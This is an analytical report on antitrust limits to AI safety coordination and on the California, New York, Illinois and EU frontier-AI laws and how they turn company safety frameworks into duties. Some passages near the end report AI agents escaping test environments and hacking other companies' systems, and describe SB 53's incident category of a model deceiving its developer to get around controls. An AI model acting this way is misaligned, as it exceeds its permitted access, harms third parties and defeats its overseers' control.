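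Guidance could come fairly soon. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC invited comments on new guidelines for cooperation between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies for safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity work, and the Mercatus Center asked for guidance on safety testing and standards. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan.

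But guidance describes only what the federal agencies intend to do. It does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. A waiver from the administration alone would have the same limits. Only Congress can remove the risk of private suits under federal law, and the experts trusted Congress least to draft a sensible rule. Felstead prefers a statute that requires every developer to stop at specified thresholds, because developers would not be conspiring by obeying a law.

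### Is antitrust an excuse?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A rule that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader more than its rivals.

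An agreement on speed carries real legal risk. The subscribers sued within a week of the essay, and the head of an enforcement agency had already expressed suspicion. But antitrust is a poor excuse for neglecting most other safety work, because no company needs a rival's consent to test for longer, publish a fuller system card or hold back a model. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Altman's reply to Amodei makes it harder for OpenAI in particular to blame the law for inaction.

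A company that is sincere about its antitrust concerns should be taking the steps that require no agreement. Anthropic partly does this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily in the meantime. But Anthropic had not promised to slow down regardless of what its rivals did, although competition law would not have stopped it from doing so.

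Amodei also described how Anthropic spreads its practices without an agreement. When people join because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the employers they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he has an interest in believing it. Asking recruits to carry a message comes close to contacting a rival through an intermediary, but the recruits are telling the rival that it is losing staff, which gives it a reason to compete harder.

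## Laws that turned the practices into duties

A law avoids the antitrust problem because rivals that obey the same statute do not need an agreement with one another. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on the most capable AI models. Legislators mostly adopted practices that leading companies already followed, such as publishing a safety framework and issuing a report with each new model. They left out most of the more burdensome practices. None of the three states requires a company to release a model in stages or to pause work on a dangerous one.

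### What each law requires

The state laws share much of their text. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) found that New York's RAISE Act has the same scope as SB 53 apart from a few qualifiers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the third law built on the same template.

The EU's AI Act is a much broader statute. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming). Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

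| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same | At least 10^25 training operations, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver |
| Main documents | Public framework, and a public report with each new model | Same | Same | Under the Code, a framework and reports for the AI Office |
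| Outside checks | Company describes how it uses outside assessors | Same | Annual independent audit | Under the Code, outside evaluators for most new models |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

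Under the state laws, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments. Smaller developers of covered models publish a basic report. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now impose the fines in the table, inspect models and restrict their sale.

The thresholds for coverage are based on computing power rather than what a model can do. A developer that trains efficiently could therefore sell one of the world's best models without any state requiring a report on it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

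### Where the wording came from

California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as a best practice, but that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. They aimed to make every large developer do what the leading ones already did. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this finding almost word for word, along with California's list of ten subjects that a framework must cover.

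Several of those subjects, including thresholds and the safeguards they trigger, come from the design that Anthropic introduced in 2023. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks for much the same, with "systemic risk tiers" in place of thresholds. It contains no acknowledgement like California's, but leading companies had been publishing such frameworks for nearly two years by then.

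The states also accept a system card or model card as the report, provided it contains the required information. Under California's definition, a company deploys a model when it lets a third party use it, so calling a release experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would not excuse a missing report on a covered model. A "substantially modified" model needs a report too, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial.

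Legislators had tried to go further than the companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California State Assembly's analysis called SB 53 "much narrower" and "very light-touch". In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025).

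Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments, which became law in March 2026. The amendments removed the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Andrews, writing for a privacy professionals' association, reported that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. So New York copied California partly because companies preferred California's version.

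### How a promise becomes enforceable

Suppose a large developer writes in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for two weeks. In 2024, a company that cut this to three days risked little more than bad publicity. Under SB 53, the developer has to follow the framework it publishes. Davis Polk points out that this makes the act more than a disclosure law. Cutting the tests to three days would be a violation, and falsely stating that they had lasted two weeks could be another. The developer may change its framework, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

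The fines are small. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. In the two-company example, the penalty had to equal nearly a full period's earnings to preserve the norm when a breach took four periods to detect.

The laws may do more by exposing breaches sooner. California and Illinois protect employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report a violation. This could matter a good deal, since OpenAI's own staff revealed that it had shortened its tests. New York's act has no such protection. All three states also require large developers to send officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, though these summaries stay confidential.

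Illinois's audits should help most with detecting noncompliance. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. In the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the requirements.

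Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is hard to violate. A company can put its more ambitious promises in a different document, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate documents for legal compliance. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers a company's other publications too, but a company that sincerely announces a safeguard and drops it a year later has not necessarily misled anyone.

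### What companies can still decide

No state sets the thresholds, so a company can lawfully choose one that its models will not reach for years. It can also keep a clause that makes its safeguards depend on what competitors do, because relaxing a safeguard under that clause still follows the company's own framework. In February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for almost two months, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. At most, the law required Anthropic to publish and justify the new policy.

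Companies that sign the EU Code accept more obligations. They must justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable and forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached. At least once a year after a model goes on sale, they must review their framework and record any times they did not follow it. The AI Office receives the unredacted text. If a company finds a model's risk unacceptable under the criteria it wrote itself, it must add safeguards and reassess the model before selling it.

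The Code is also more specific about testing. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days (about four weeks) with a model before release, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff. Two developers told the Future of Life Institute that their maximum was two to three weeks. This does not show a breach, because they answered before enforcement began and the 20 days are only a recommendation.

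The three state laws do not support company limits on military use. All three exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the catastrophic risks that companies must manage, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The state laws also do not let officials halt a release because the model is dangerous. The Commerce Department used export controls when it forced Anthropic to shut off Fable 5.

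The duty to report incidents is narrow too. Under SB 53, an incident counts if someone dies or is injured through loss of control or theft of the model's weights, or if a catastrophic risk causes actual harm. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. As far as the public knows, the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify as deception. But an agent can break into another company's systems without deceiving its developer.

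### Conduct before and after the deadlines

A safety practice that lasted beyond 2025 may have lasted because of these laws, or because companies expected them, and system cards show why this is hard to rule out. The EU's duties began on 2 August 2025, and all of that year's missing or late cards were for models released before then. xAI published its late card for Grok 4 and its finished framework later that month. The leading models released that autumn had cards on the day of release.

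If law led companies to improve their public cards, it was probably because they expected new requirements. The Code mainly requires them to report to the AI Office, and California's duty to publish did not begin until January 2026. Criticism explains the timing about equally well, since Google had faced complaints all spring and employees of rival companies had attacked xAI in July.

Promises to pause are a useful comparison because the same companies made them and no law required them. SB 53 did not start the retreat from these promises, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already added clauses in early 2025, before it passed, that made their promises depend on what competitors do. Anthropic withdrew its promise after the act took effect. The promises weakened while the publication of cards, which legislators backed, recovered. But publishing a card costs a company much less than pausing,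 and legislators may have required cards for that reason, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of law from the effect of cost.

Frameworks also changed as the deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks or expanded existing ones, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks more than a year before any of these legal duties began, so no law required them to do so. The duties may explain why they have added detail, and SB 53 would make it illegal for a large developer with a covered model to drop its framework altogether.

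It is hard to compare companies by legal coverage. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Mistral as a signatory but not Meta, yet the institute found a published framework at Meta and no full one at Mistral. California's law could explain part of this difference, because Meta easily exceeds its revenue threshold and Mistral may not. Mistral may also have given the AI Office an unpublished framework. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had neither signed the Code nor published a full framework, but they are not clearly exempt from the EU Act, which applies to any sufficiently large model offered in Europe.

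### The first enforcement steps

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. SB 53 allows the state to penalise a company that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it. A company that follows a weak framework does not break that rule, so a claim that the safeguards were inadequate would need another legal basis.

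The European Commission has moved more slowly but has stronger powers. The Next Web reported that by mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

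Such a case could depend on whether the Act covers models that are not yet on sale. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exempts the tests in which the agents escaped. The companies signed a Code that covers a model's whole life, including its development, but the Code explains how to comply with the Act and cannot extend it, so the lawyers' argument is serious. California's law avoids this problem by requiring a company's framework to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use.

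### Did legislators fix the standards too early?

Companies wrote their first frameworks when nobody knew which tests or safeguards would work. One objection to these laws is that they turn those early guesses into a permanent standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, and a company that meets it can tell critics that it has done everything the law requires. Even Illinois's audits will check each company against its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes, so a clean audit could make a weak framework look respectable.

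OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 is consistent with this worry, since the law mostly requires what OpenAI already did. But a company that wanted to be careful and feared being undercut would likely endorse it too, because the law also binds its large rivals.

Supporters of the laws can reply that early practice was only a starting point. Illinois added audits less than ten months after California acted. Companies must review their frameworks every year and explain how they incorporate the industry's best practices. A bill drafted that July in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would go further by having licensed reviewers assess whether a very large developer's framework is adequate. That would address the objection about audits. The bill had not become law when Illinois's governor signed SB 315, and the state audits do not depend on it.

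The EU Code requires a framework to be at least "state of the art", so the standard for compliance should rise as companies learn. This gives the AI Office grounds to object when one company falls behind the rest. The requirement works less well when the leading companies all weaken the same promise, as they did with pausing, because regulators then have no stricter current practice to cite. CSET suggested that the Code, as a minimum standard, might shape expectations worldwide.
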